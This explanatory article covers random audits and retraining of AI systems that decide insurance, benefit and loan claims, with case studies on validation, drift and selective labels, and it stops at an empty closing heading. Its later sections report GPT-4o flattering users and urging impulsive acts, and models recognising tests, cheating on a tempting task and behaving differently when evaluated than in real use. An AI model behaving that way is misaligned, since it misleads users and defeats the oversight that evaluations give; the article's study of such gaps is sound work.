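# Random audits of AI decisions and retraining after deployment

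## What a random audit is and how it leads to retraining

An insurer can use an AI system to decide claims. The system reads the form, the policy and the supporting records, compares the case with patterns it learned from past claims, and accepts or rejects it. Benefit agencies and lenders can use similar systems, so "claim" here means any request the system decides, such as one for payment, benefits or a loan.

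*Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from the American health policy research organisation KFF, cites a survey of 93 health insurers in 16 states in which 84% of respondents used AI or machine learning. The uses ranged from disease management to prior authorisation, in which an insurer decides before treatment whether it will pay, so the 84% figure doesn't show how many insurers let software reject claims. KFF also reports that AI systems can help insurers sort cases and make coverage decisions, often with no human involvement.

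Before such a system goes into use, its developers validate it by testing it on cases whose right answers they already know. Deployment begins when the system starts to decide live cases. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, counts the time after deployment from "at least partial working operation", so a trial on one region's claims would qualify. Rao, Keller and colleagues want testing to continue past that point because developers run most earlier tests in controlled settings, which leave out much of what happens in real use.

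One kind of error is especially easy to miss in real use. A wrong rejection is the rejection of a claim that the system should have accepted under the rules that apply. The claimant may pay the bill or go without, and the file then looks like every other rejected file. What the insurer lacks is a label: the correct answer for that case, which can come from a careful review or from later events. (Researchers speak of selective labels when correct answers become known only for cases decided one way.)

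A random audit supplies the missing labels for a small part of the caseload. A computer selects decisions at random, each with a known probability of selection, and reviewers decide those cases afresh. Because the selection is random, the error rate in the sample is an estimate of the error rate among all the decisions. Developers can also use the labels as corrected examples for retraining, which means updating the model (the part of the system that learned from past cases) on newer or corrected data, then testing and releasing the new version.

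### The audit cycle

The work runs in this order:

1. The system decides claims, and the insurer keeps each decision together with the information the system had at the time.
2. A program draws a random sample of the decisions and records the audit probability of each, meaning the chance it had of selection.
3. Reviewers investigate every sampled case and write down the label.
4. Analysts compare the labels with the decisions and estimate how often the system is wrong overall.
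5. Investigators look for the cause of the errors.
6. Engineers repair the fault or retrain the model.
7. They test the new version on cases with known answers, and perhaps in a shadow test, where it runs on live claims while nobody acts on its decisions.
8. The insurer releases the new version.
9. The program starts sampling again, now from the new version's decisions.

Retraining is only one possible repair. Suppose reviewers notice that many of the wrong rejections involve physiotherapy. If a scanner has been dropping the second page of the referral letter, the scanning has to be fixed, because a retrained model would still receive incomplete letters. If the table of covered treatments is out of date, someone has to correct it. But if the model learned from years of past decisions in which staff wrongly refused physiotherapy, it needs retraining on corrected examples. NIST's *Manage*,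 a chapter of the agency's guidance on AI risk, likewise notes that an improvement may involve changing business procedures and not the model. NIST also advises organisations to set criteria that an updated component must meet before it goes back into use.

Sampling has to continue after the release because the fix may have failed or caused new errors. Even an unchanged model can become less accurate because of drift, which is change over time in the cases a system receives or in the right answers to them. California has put the outline of this cycle into law for health insurance. According to KFF's summary of the statute, insurers must periodically assess and revise the AI tools they use to review care, to make them as accurate and reliable as possible.

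### Audits of human decisions came first

Government agencies audited samples of clerks' decisions long before they used AI. The US government set up quality control systems for family welfare payments in 1973 and for Medicaid and food stamps in 1978. By 1984 error rates in all three programmes had dropped to nearly half their original level, according to *Managing Welfare*, a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. The drop can't be credited to the audits alone, because from 1981 states also stood to lose federal money if their excess payments passed a legal threshold.

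In the same year the Department of Labor began a programme for unemployment benefits called Random Audit. GAO's *An Assessment Of Random Audit* (1984) reports that each week, staff in every participating state drew about eight payments at random and investigated them in detail. They estimated that 14% of the benefit money in the five pilot states was overpayment, with individual states ranging from about 7% to 24%. They also recorded the causes, the main one being that claimants were not actively looking for work.

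Acting on the audit results was harder than getting them. Fifteen states had run their audits long enough to make effective corrections, and a programme official believed about half of those states were doing at least a satisfactory job. Some had changed laws, forms and staff training, while others had apparently changed little. GAO attributed much of this to the department, which had at first left corrections to the states.

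The programme became mandatory in 1987 and later took the name Benefit Accuracy Measurement. Its manual, the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement State Operations Handbook*, describes nearly the whole cycle above, with people in place of the model. States draw samples, investigate, compute error rates, plan corrections, and check later samples to see whether the corrections worked. Staff correct individual mistakes where they can, but the main purpose is to find system-wide problems and so prevent future errors. Investigators therefore establish the cause of each error, who was responsible, and what the agency and the employer had done beforehand, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *UI Benefit Accuracy Measurement Fact Sheet*.

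The original Random Audit sampled only people who were receiving benefits. GAO warned that this probably made the estimate of underpayments, below 1% in the pilot states, too low. The department did not add denied claims to the samples until 2001.

### A worked example

Suppose an insurer's AI system decides 100,000 claims in a month, of which 90,000 are valid and 10,000 are invalid. The system rejects 9,000 of the invalid claims and 2,700 of the valid ones.

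| | System accepts | System rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid claims | 87,300 | 2,700 | 90,000 |
| Invalid claims | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 88,300 | 11,700 | 100,000 |

The system is right in 87,300 + 9,000 cases, so it is 96.3% accurate, but a system that accepted everything would already be 90% accurate.

The 2,700 wrong rejections give two different rates. The valid-claim rejection rate divides them by all valid claims, which gives 2,700 / 90,000 = 3%. The wrong-rejection share divides them by all rejections, which gives 2,700 / 11,700 = 23.1%. The first is the chance that a valid claim will be rejected, and the second is the chance that a rejection picked at random from that month is wrong. An insurer can therefore quote 3% and a patients' group 23%, and both can be correct.

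The figures lie so far apart because valid claims outnumber invalid ones nine to one. Three per cent of a very large group is still a lot of people, and they land in a fairly small pile of rejections. In symbols, let *v* be the fraction of claims that are valid, *r* the valid-claim rejection rate, and *c* the fraction of invalid claims that the system rejects. Then

wrong-rejection share = *v r* / (*v r* + (1 − *v*) *c*)

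With *v* = 0.9, *r* = 0.03 and *c* = 0.9, this gives 0.027 / 0.117, or 23.1%.

The wrong-rejection share can therefore change even if the system treats each kind of claim the same way. If 20,000 of next month's 100,000 claims are invalid, the system rejects 18,000 of those and 2,400 valid ones, and the share falls to 11.8%. If only 2,000 are invalid, the share rises to 62%. The system rejects 3% of valid claims in every case. A manager who watched only the share could mistake a change in the mix of claims for an improvement in the system.

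The insurer's staff know only the totals in the table's bottom row, 88,300 acceptances and 11,700 rejections. They need an audit to estimate how many of those decisions were right and wrong. Suppose reviewers re-check 400 rejections picked at random and find that 92, or 23%, were wrong. That implies about 2,700 wrong rejections for the month, though a different sample of 400 would have given a somewhat different estimate. An audit of rejections estimates the wrong-rejection share directly. To estimate the valid-claim rejection rate, the reviewers also need the number of valid claims. Nearly all of those are among the acceptances, so the reviewers have to sample acceptances too.

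### How it differs from other checks

Most organisations that decide claims already check some of their decisions. The commonest checks do useful work, but they cannot supply the 23.1%.

One alternative to a random audit is to review only the cases that the system flags. Many models attach a confidence score to each decision, and the insurer can send low-scoring rejections to a person. This catches errors with low scores but misses those with high scores, such as when the model misapplies a rule to every claim of one type. Suppose staff in the example review 1,000 flagged rejections and reverse 400. That 40% error rate applies only to the flagged rejections, and another 2,300 wrong rejections remain among the 10,700 that nobody reviewed.

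The unemployment audits indicate how much a targeted search can miss. States already had ways to detect overpayments, such as matching benefit records against the wages employers reported. GAO found that in the five pilot states, the overpayments estimated from random samples were nine times the total those methods had identified. Some of the gap may come from the effort spent on each sampled case rather than from random selection, but a ninefold difference is hard to explain by effort alone.

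Targeted review is still useful because it can find more errors per hour of work, but it must be kept separate from the random sample. The U.S. Department of Labor explains that a fraud investigator can follow a tip, while an accuracy investigator must stick to the cases the computer selected, because any other choice would make the statistics unreliable. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes a similar compromise for checking research that AI systems carry out. Auditors may choose much of their work by importance or signs of risk, but a portion should be random so that they can track trends.

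Waiting for appeals takes even less work because claimants find the errors themselves, but few claimants appeal. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) counts about 85 million denied in-network claims on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace for individual health plans. Consumers appealed fewer than 1% of them, and insurers upheld their decisions in 66% of the appeals. At an appeal rate of 1%, the 11,700 rejections in the example would lead to 117 appeals. Even if every appeal involved a valid claim and succeeded, 2,583 wrong rejections would stand.

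The success rate of appeals also doesn't show how many of the other rejections were wrong. In Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the traditional federal health plan for older Americans, insurers partly or fully reversed 80.7% of the prior-authorisation denials that were appealed in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). But only 11.5% of denials were appealed, and the people who appealed selected themselves, so they may have had stronger cases than the rest or more persistent doctors. If every reversal counts as an error, the known errors come to about 9% of all denials. The true share could then be anywhere from 9%, if all the unappealed denials were right, to 98%, if all of them were wrong. Even the 9% is uncertain, since KFF points out that a reversal may mean only that the first request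 lacked a document.

The last common check is an audit of the organisation's paperwork, meaning its policies, controls and records of training. In November 2026 UnitedHealth Group, the parent of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, published an outside review of how the insurer writes the medical policies behind its coverage decisions. The reviewers found that all nine sample policies they examined met their criteria, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Care Services Management Report and Context*. The review did not cover how the insurer applies those policies to patients, as Pifer Parduhn (2026) reported for the trade publication Healthcare Dive in *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials*. A sound policy is worth having, but an organisation that has one can still have any wrong-rejection share, because a model or a clerk can misapply a good rule.

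The unemployment programme has a quality review separate from its accuracy audit. The quality review grades the fact-finding, the application of law and the written decision. The U.S. Department of Labor cautions that this review "does not inform the system about the accuracy of the determination".

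## What one-time validation shows and where it stops

Suppose that before the insurer in the worked example released its system, the developers validated it on 2,000 valid claims picked at random from the previous year's files, and it rejected 60 of them. That gives an estimated valid-claim rejection rate of 60 / 2,000, or 3%. Like any estimate from a sample, this one needs a margin. For an error rate *p* measured on *n* randomly chosen cases, the usual 95% margin is approximately

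1.96 × √(*p* (1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here it comes to 0.75 percentage points, so the developers can estimate the true rate at roughly 2.3% to 3.7%. A range calculated this way contains the true rate in about 95 of every 100 such tests. With 90,000 valid claims a month, they should expect between 2,000 and 3,400 wrong rejections a month.

That is a lot to know before release, but the figure applies only to the version the developers tested, running as it did in the test, and to claims like last year's. It includes only what the people who supplied the answers would call errors. The margin of error covers only random variation in which claims were sampled.

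Luck matters most when errors are rare. A system with a 1% error rate would decide 300 test claims without a mistake about one time in twenty, so a perfect score doesn't rule out that rate. A test can also miss errors that affect small groups of claims. If one valid claim in 1,000 is for a home ventilator, the 2,000 test claims contain about two of them. The system could reject every ventilator claim, and its overall error rate would change by only a tenth of a percentage point.

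### An estimate from one place may not hold in another

Hospitals have some of the best measurements of how well a validation result holds beyond the original test. Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, supplies a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100 and alerts staff when the score passes a cut-off. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model's second version on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems. Their main measure, the area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1.

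| Health system | Area under the curve (95% range) | Cut-off that catches 60% of sepsis cases | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 (0.81–0.83) | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 (0.85–0.86) | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 (0.90–0.91) | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 (0.92–0.93) | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

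Each margin of error is about 0.01, yet the best and worst sites differ by 0.10. Michigan's result, though precise, would have been a poor guide to MetroHealth's. Epic's own tests at three sites had given 0.83 to 0.86. Wong, Currey and colleagues call their results consistent with that, though only the Oregon figure falls inside the range. They collected the data straight after each site switched on the new version, so the model had little time to go out of date. They suspect the gap comes from differences between patients instead, because the model did worse at the two sites made up only of specialist referral hospitals, where cases are more complex.

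The cut-offs differ even more. Michigan needed a cut-off of 14 to catch 60% of its sepsis cases, so it would have caught fewer with Emory's cut-off of 37. An insurer takes the same risk if it sets a confidence threshold on one region's claims and applies it in another.

The last column concerns patients the estimates don't cover. The model's scores are unreliable in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers left out people who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up nearly a third of all sepsis cases at Michigan. A claims test has the same gap if the developers drop files with missing documents, because real claimants will keep sending such files.

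### The cases or the rules change

Drift is the best-known reason for an estimate to go wrong, but it is hard to isolate, as the first version of Epic's sepsis model illustrates. Epic built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. University of Michigan researchers then tested the model, which hundreds of hospitals were already using, on 38,455 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019. They reported an area under the curve of 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021).

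The model may have decayed over a few years, but the researchers also tested it in a different place, Michigan, and used a different definition of sepsis. All three factors may have contributed to the result, and the single figure of 0.63 can't separate their effects. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. The choice of definition matters in a similar way in insurance, where a system can agree very well with what staff decided in the past but less well with what the policy entitles people to.

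*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other outside tests of the first version produced scores from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. In 2022 Epic released a second version, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues ran both versions at their four sites. The first scored between 0.65 and 0.84, and the second did better at every site. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the second version in live care, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first.

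A sudden change in cases is easier to see. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from the first version of the sepsis model in the weeks around each health system's first COVID-19 case. Between the third week before that case and the third week after it, the number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, while daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020.

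The researchers did not measure accuracy, so the extra alerts may have been right. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and the remaining patients were sicker on average. An insurer whose system suddenly rejected twice as many claims would face the same ambiguity, since the increase could come from more invalid claims or from more mistakes by the system. Statistical tests can detect that the claims have changed, but someone still has to work out which claims in a sample should have been rejected.

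A change in the rules can be harder to notice because the system's output may stay the same. In the worked example, the system correctly rejects 9,000 invalid claims a month. Suppose 1,000 of those are for hearing tests, which the policy does not cover, and the insurer starts covering them in January. If nobody updates the system, it will keep rejecting all 1,000 each month, now wrongly.

| | Before the rule change | After the rule change |
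|---|---|---|
| Total rejections | 11,700 | 11,700 |
| Wrong rejections | 2,700 | 3,700 |
| Valid-claim rejection rate | 3.0% | 4.1% |
| Wrong-rejection share | 23.1% | 31.6% |

The claims and the totals on the insurer's dashboard are the same as before. Comparing this month's claims with last year's would also show no difference, because the change was in the policy. An audit could find the errors if the reviewers apply the new rule.

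Deployment can itself cause drift. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that sepsis alerts may prompt doctors to order more cultures and antibiotics, which the study used to decide who had sepsis. The alerts could then make the model look more accurate than it was. Sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels at all four sites, which suggests that the effect was small. A claims system could influence doctors in a similar way if they learned which wording gets a treatment approved and used it in every request.

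### The deployed system differs from the tested one

Even if the claims and rules don't change, the system running in production may differ from the one the developers tested. A model depends on software to pass it requests, chips to run on and code to turn its calculations into an answer, and engineers change all of these without changing the model itself.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes problems with the company's Claude models in August and September 2025. On August 5, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, which sent many more requests to the wrong servers. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4, a month after the fault began.

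About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Their later messages tended to go there too, so some users got a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. Customers who used Claude through other companies' cloud services were mostly unaffected. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

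Two more bugs appeared in late August. A wrong setting on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The other affected how Claude picks its next word. Claude calculates a probability for each candidate and chooses among the likely ones, which Anthropic's code found with a fast approximate method. Under some conditions that method returned completely wrong candidates. A workaround had hidden this fault since December 2024, but engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. Whether the bug appeared depended on unrelated factors, including whether debugging tools were switched on, so a test could pass on a request that would fail a moment later.

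Anthropic had checks in place. Its engineers normally ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, tried changes by hand and released them to a small group first. The company gives several reasons why these missed the bugs:

- Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final answers could still score well.
- The evaluations were noisy, meaning that results varied a lot by chance.
- Each bug had different symptoms on different platforms, and the reports did not point to one cause.
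- Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had met the problem.

Some arithmetic shows how little a small routing fault moves an average. Suppose a claims system wrongly rejects 3% of valid claims on the right server and 30% on the wrong one. If 0.8% of claims go to the wrong server, the overall rate is

0.992 × 3% + 0.008 × 30% = 3.2%

If 0.8% of claims are misrouted, the overall error rate stays well inside the validation's margin of 2.3% to 3.7%, even though the affected claimants face ten times the usual risk of an error. If 16% are misrouted, the overall rate is 7.3%, which is hard to overlook. A random audit would also have trouble detecting the 0.8% fault unless it was very large or the analysts sorted the errors by server. But it could include misrouted claims, whereas a test on a separate, correctly configured machine never would. Anthropic has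 since said that it will run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its users.

### The tests leave out what goes wrong

Anthropic's problems came from bugs, but in April 2025 OpenAI released a model that worked as built and had passed its developers' main tests, then withdrew it within days. The release was an update to GPT-4o, a model behind the chatbot ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

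OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested a new version of its model before release. The new version generally did well on stored test questions, including those about behaviour. It also did well in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who got it with those of other users. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's written principles for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time.

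The only warning came from experienced staff, who talk with each new OpenAI model before launch. Some of them said this one felt slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the good test results, and it launched the model because users in the trial had liked it. It later described this as "the wrong call". The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

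A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. Among other changes, the update trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI also uses in its A/B tests. People often like being agreed with, so a model that had learned to please them would get good ratings in the test too. Collecting more ratings would have made the misleading result more precise without correcting it.

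The same problem can arise in insurance. In the earlier case, staff wrongly refused physiotherapy for years. If developers train a model on those decisions and also use them as the right answers in the test, each wrong refusal the model copies counts as correct, and its measured error rate could be close to zero. A further difficulty is that often nobody established whether a past rejection was right. Fresh review of the test cases would remove the copied errors, but only for the kinds of claim the developers thought to include.

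OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and letting doubts about a model's behaviour block a launch even when its metrics look good. These changes are sensible, and the new tests will catch sycophancy if it returns, but OpenAI concedes that its evaluations "won't catch everything".

### The model recognises the test

Some newer models can detect signs that they are being tested, a difficulty that older software never posed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November 2026. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

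The 96% figure undermines the assumption that the model took the test for real use, which makes good behaviour in the test weaker evidence of good behaviour afterwards. The figure alone isn't enough to tell how much weaker. A model can consider the possibility that it is in a test without believing it, or believe it and still behave as it would anywhere else. The figure also covers only tests. If the model raised the same suspicion just as often in ordinary work, the suspicion would not help it tell the two apart.

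In Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2, a reviewing system judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. The blogger cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic published little about how, or how much, the choices changed.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried a direct experiment on the related model Claude Fable 5.2. The task was an artificial one that tempts models to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate dropped to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but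 a fall from 34% to 7% is large.

A broader comparison by OpenAI researchers points the other way. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and must decide what to do. All six did worse in the safety tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling the models only that it was a test made no significant difference, but telling them the test's true purpose or a false one shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions.

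The two findings may be compatible. The line that peralice added mentioned a test and hinted that it measured behaviour. On that reading, a model's guess about the test's purpose matters more than the fact that it is being tested, and the test can make the model look better or worse than it is, depending on the guess. An insurer could not correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount from the test score, because it wouldn't know whether the score was too high or too low.

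Developers can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises a test, but a model may recognise a test without writing so. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that help overseers catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

All this evidence comes from general-purpose models, most of them working as agents. A simple model that turns a claim form into a score can't distinguish a test from real use. A general-purpose language model could, if an insurer used it to decide claims and tested it on invented ones with suspiciously tidy paperwork. A random audit largely avoids this problem because the audit program can draw its sample after the decisions, so nothing in a claim reveals whether a reviewer will check it.

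### Why validation is still needed

Thorough testing before release is still worthwhile, even though its estimate can fail in many ways, because an audit can only find an error after it has affected a claimant. Suppose a faulty version rejects 30% of valid claims. If the insurer receives 90,000 valid claims a month, that version would wrongly reject 27,000 before the first monthly audit was reported. A test on 100 valid claims, which might take a few days to prepare, would show about 30 rejections, and the insurer would stop the release.

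Developers can also choose which cases to test, however rare they are in practice. If they worry about ventilators, they can test the system on 200 ventilator claims. In the worked example, about 90 people a month make a valid claim for a ventilator. If the system rejected them all, a random audit of 400 rejections would include about three of those claims. An alert reviewer might see a pattern in three cases, but all 90 people would already have been refused.

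Validation also gives the audit a baseline. If a system rejected 3% of valid claims in validation and an audit later finds that it rejects 5%, something may have changed after release, or validation may have missed something. If the rate was already 5% in validation, the audit result suggests that the system was never better and that someone chose to release it anyway.

Many organisations do too little validation. Wong, Currey and colleagues write that health systems commonly install sepsis prediction tools without testing them on their own patients, and they advise hospitals to validate the Epic model locally. The same advice suits an insurer that buys a claims system from a vendor, because the vendor's error rate describes the vendor's test cases. If careful reviewers decided a few hundred of the insurer's past claims afresh, comparing their decisions with the system's would show whether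 that rate is roughly right for the people the insurer covers.

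## Why rejected claims need their own checks

Once a claims system is in use, most of the errors that come to light without an audit are claims it paid but should have refused. If the system wrongly pays a physiotherapy bill, an accountant may notice that the clinic billed twice for one session, or a fraud investigator may find that the patient never attended. Either discovery gives the insurer a label for a claim it paid. If the system refuses a bill it should have paid, no money leaves the account, and neither the accountant nor the investigator has a reason to open the file.

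In the worked example, the system accepts 88,300 claims, of which 1,000 are invalid. If the insurer eventually discovers all 1,000, it will calculate an error rate of 1.1%, which is correct for the claims it paid. But the system also wrongly rejected 2,700 valid claims. These make up 73% of its 3,700 errors that month, and the insurer has no labels for rejected claims. This is the problem of selective labels, in which the decision determines whether anyone learns the right answer.

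Waiting for more data doesn't help. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that the error measured on labelled cases can differ from the true error however large the sample grows, because the labelled cases differ from the rest. Ten years of paid claims would give the insurer a very precise figure of 1.1% for paid claims, but the error rate across all claims could still be different.

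The information missing after a rejection varies by field. When a bank refuses a loan, nobody can observe whether the applicant would have repaid it. Software that trades cryptocurrency tokens, by contrast, can decline to buy a token and still watch its price afterwards (*Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling*, 2026). A rejected insurance claim falls between these cases. Its validity depends on the policy and on facts that already exist, so a reviewer can often determine it, but only if the insurer orders a review.

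### The hidden side depends on the system

In some systems, wrong approvals are harder to notice than wrong rejections. If a content-review system removes a harmless post, the author may well complain, but the platform may not learn that a harmful post was passed unless a user reports it. Many of the unnoticed errors are therefore among the posts that the system passed.

In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) studied a similar case, a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County that receives more than 15,000 calls a year. Call workers decide which reports to investigate. The researchers could see whether a child was placed outside the home within two years if the report was investigated, but not if it was screened out. A model trained on the investigated cases therefore learns about risk only among children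 whom a worker was already worried about.

Some organisations fill the gap with assumed labels, which makes it harder to see. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) describes medical datasets that label untested patients as healthy. Doctors test women too rarely for heart disease, so a model trained on such records may also recommend too few tests for women. An insurer does the same thing if it records every rejected claim as invalid. An analyst who later opens the database will find a label for every claim and may not realise that the system supplied 11,700 of them.

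### When accepted cases can stand in for rejected ones

When some outcomes are unknown, statisticians often let similar cases with known outcomes stand in for the missing ones. Suppose 1,000 people without a steady job apply to a lender that has enough money for 250 of them. The lender draws lots, and 50 of the 250 borrowers default. Each borrower stands in for four applicants, so the lender can estimate that 200 of the 1,000 would have defaulted. This method, called reweighting, gives each accepted case a weight equal to one divided by its chance of acceptance, here 1 / 0.25 = 4.

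Reweighting works in this example because the labels are missing at random. That term doesn't mean that the lender rejects people by lottery overall. It means that among applicants with the same recorded details, acceptance has nothing to do with the outcome:

P(accepted | details, outcome) = P(accepted | details)

Suppose that a loan officer interviews all 1,000 people and picks the 250 who seem most reliable, without writing down why. If the officer is any good at this, the other 750 would have defaulted more often than one time in five, so the estimate of 200 is too low. The labels are then missing not at random, because acceptance depends on something that predicts the outcome and isn't in the records. The lender can't check this from its own files, because the people it rejected never received loans to default on.

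*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) describes when each situation arises in lending. Labels are missing at random if a lender always decides from the recorded details alone and documents every change of policy. They are missing not at random if, for example, staff overrule the model and refuse people who have a court judgment for debt that isn't in the model's data. In practice, it is hard to tell which situation a lender is in.

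Reweighting also requires overlap, which means that every kind of case must have some chance of acceptance. A fully automated insurer can fail this requirement even though its system uses only recorded details. For example, if a lender funds nobody without a steady job, the weight for those applicants becomes 1 / 0, and there are no loans to multiply by it.

De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that overlap rarely holds under selective labels, because decision-makers reject the clearest cases every time. In New Hampshire, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail, so there may be no released defendants to compare them with. In *Hidden Tails*, Mansouri (2026) examined 390,644 applications to the online lender LendingClub from 2012. LendingClub issued no loans to the 180,903 applicants (46%) whose credit scores were below its minimum of 660. Reweighting the loans it did issue cannot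 show how often those applicants would have repaid.

Automation tends to reduce the overlap between accepted and rejected claims. A fixed model treats two claims with identical details identically, so it rejects some kinds of claim every time. If it rejects every claim for a home ventilator, there are no accepted ventilator claims to reweight. Human clerks are less consistent and would probably have accepted a few. But they might have done so because of a phone call that nobody recorded, in which case the labels would not be missing at random. An insurer that changes from clerks to software may therefore stop unrecorded information from affecting decisions but lose overlap.

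### A lender that approved loans at random

To measure how misleading accepted cases are, researchers need labels for people a lender would normally refuse. Such labels are rare, but Kozodoi and colleagues had them from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Monedo had approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would otherwise have rejected. The researchers also had data on 39,579 loans that Monedo approved in the usual way and 18,047 applications that it rejected. They counted a loan as bad if the borrower fell behind on payments for at least three months in a row. Of the loans approved in the usual way, 39% were bad, compared with 66% of those approved at random.

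These figures give a rough estimate of how many of Monedo's rejections were wrong. The company had historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. If the two groups of loans are comparable, between 73% and 84% of rejected applicants would have defaulted, so roughly 16% to 27% would have repaid. Monedo could not have learned this from its ordinary loans.

The researchers began with a simulation, in which they knew how every applicant would behave. A model approved loans, learned from the results and then approved more, for 500 rounds. The researchers measured the share of bad loans among the applicants that the model would accept. This bad-loan rate was about 1.4% in a test on previously accepted cases and about 21% among new applicants. The accepted cases had already been through the model's own screening, so they included few bad loans. New applicants included people unlike any the model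 had learned from, and it rated too many of them as safe.

Kozodoi and colleagues used Monedo's data to compare four ways of estimating how well a model would perform, and measured each estimate's error using the randomly approved loans. The table gives the typical error (the root mean square) for three performance measures. One of these, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of default and the outcome, which is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if not.

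| Method of testing | Error in area under the curve | Error in Brier score | Error in bad-loan rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted loans only | 0.123 | 0.031 | 3.6 points |
| Accepted loans, reweighted | 0.128 | 0.035 | 3.2 points |
| Reweighting combined with predicted outcomes ("doubly robust") | not available | 0.051 | 11.7 points |
| Accepted loans plus rejected applicants with simulated outcomes | 0.011 | 0.007 | 1.3 points |

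The error from using accepted loans alone is much smaller here than in the simulation, 3.6 points instead of about 20. Monedo's usual loans already included many bad ones, so they resembled the wider population more closely. The simulated figures are an example of how large the error can become, and an insurer should not expect the same gap. Reweighting barely helped on the real data, and the doubly robust method, which the researchers had to adapt to lending, did worse than ignoring the rejected applicants.

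The researchers devised the method in the last row. Suppose an old model gave a rejected applicant a 70% chance of default. A program labels that applicant "bad" with a probability of 70%, labels every other rejected applicant the same way using their own predicted probability, and tests the new model on accepted and rejected cases together. It repeats this with new random labels and averages the results. In simulations, this method did better than testing on accepted cases alone, even when the old model's probabilities were quite inaccurate.

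However, replacing an audit of claims with this method would be risky. If the old system was confident that every ventilator claim was invalid, the program would label nearly all of them invalid, and a new system that made the same mistake would get a good score. The researchers also could not have established that their method worked on Monedo's applicants if Monedo had not approved some of them at random.

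### Guessing the missing answers

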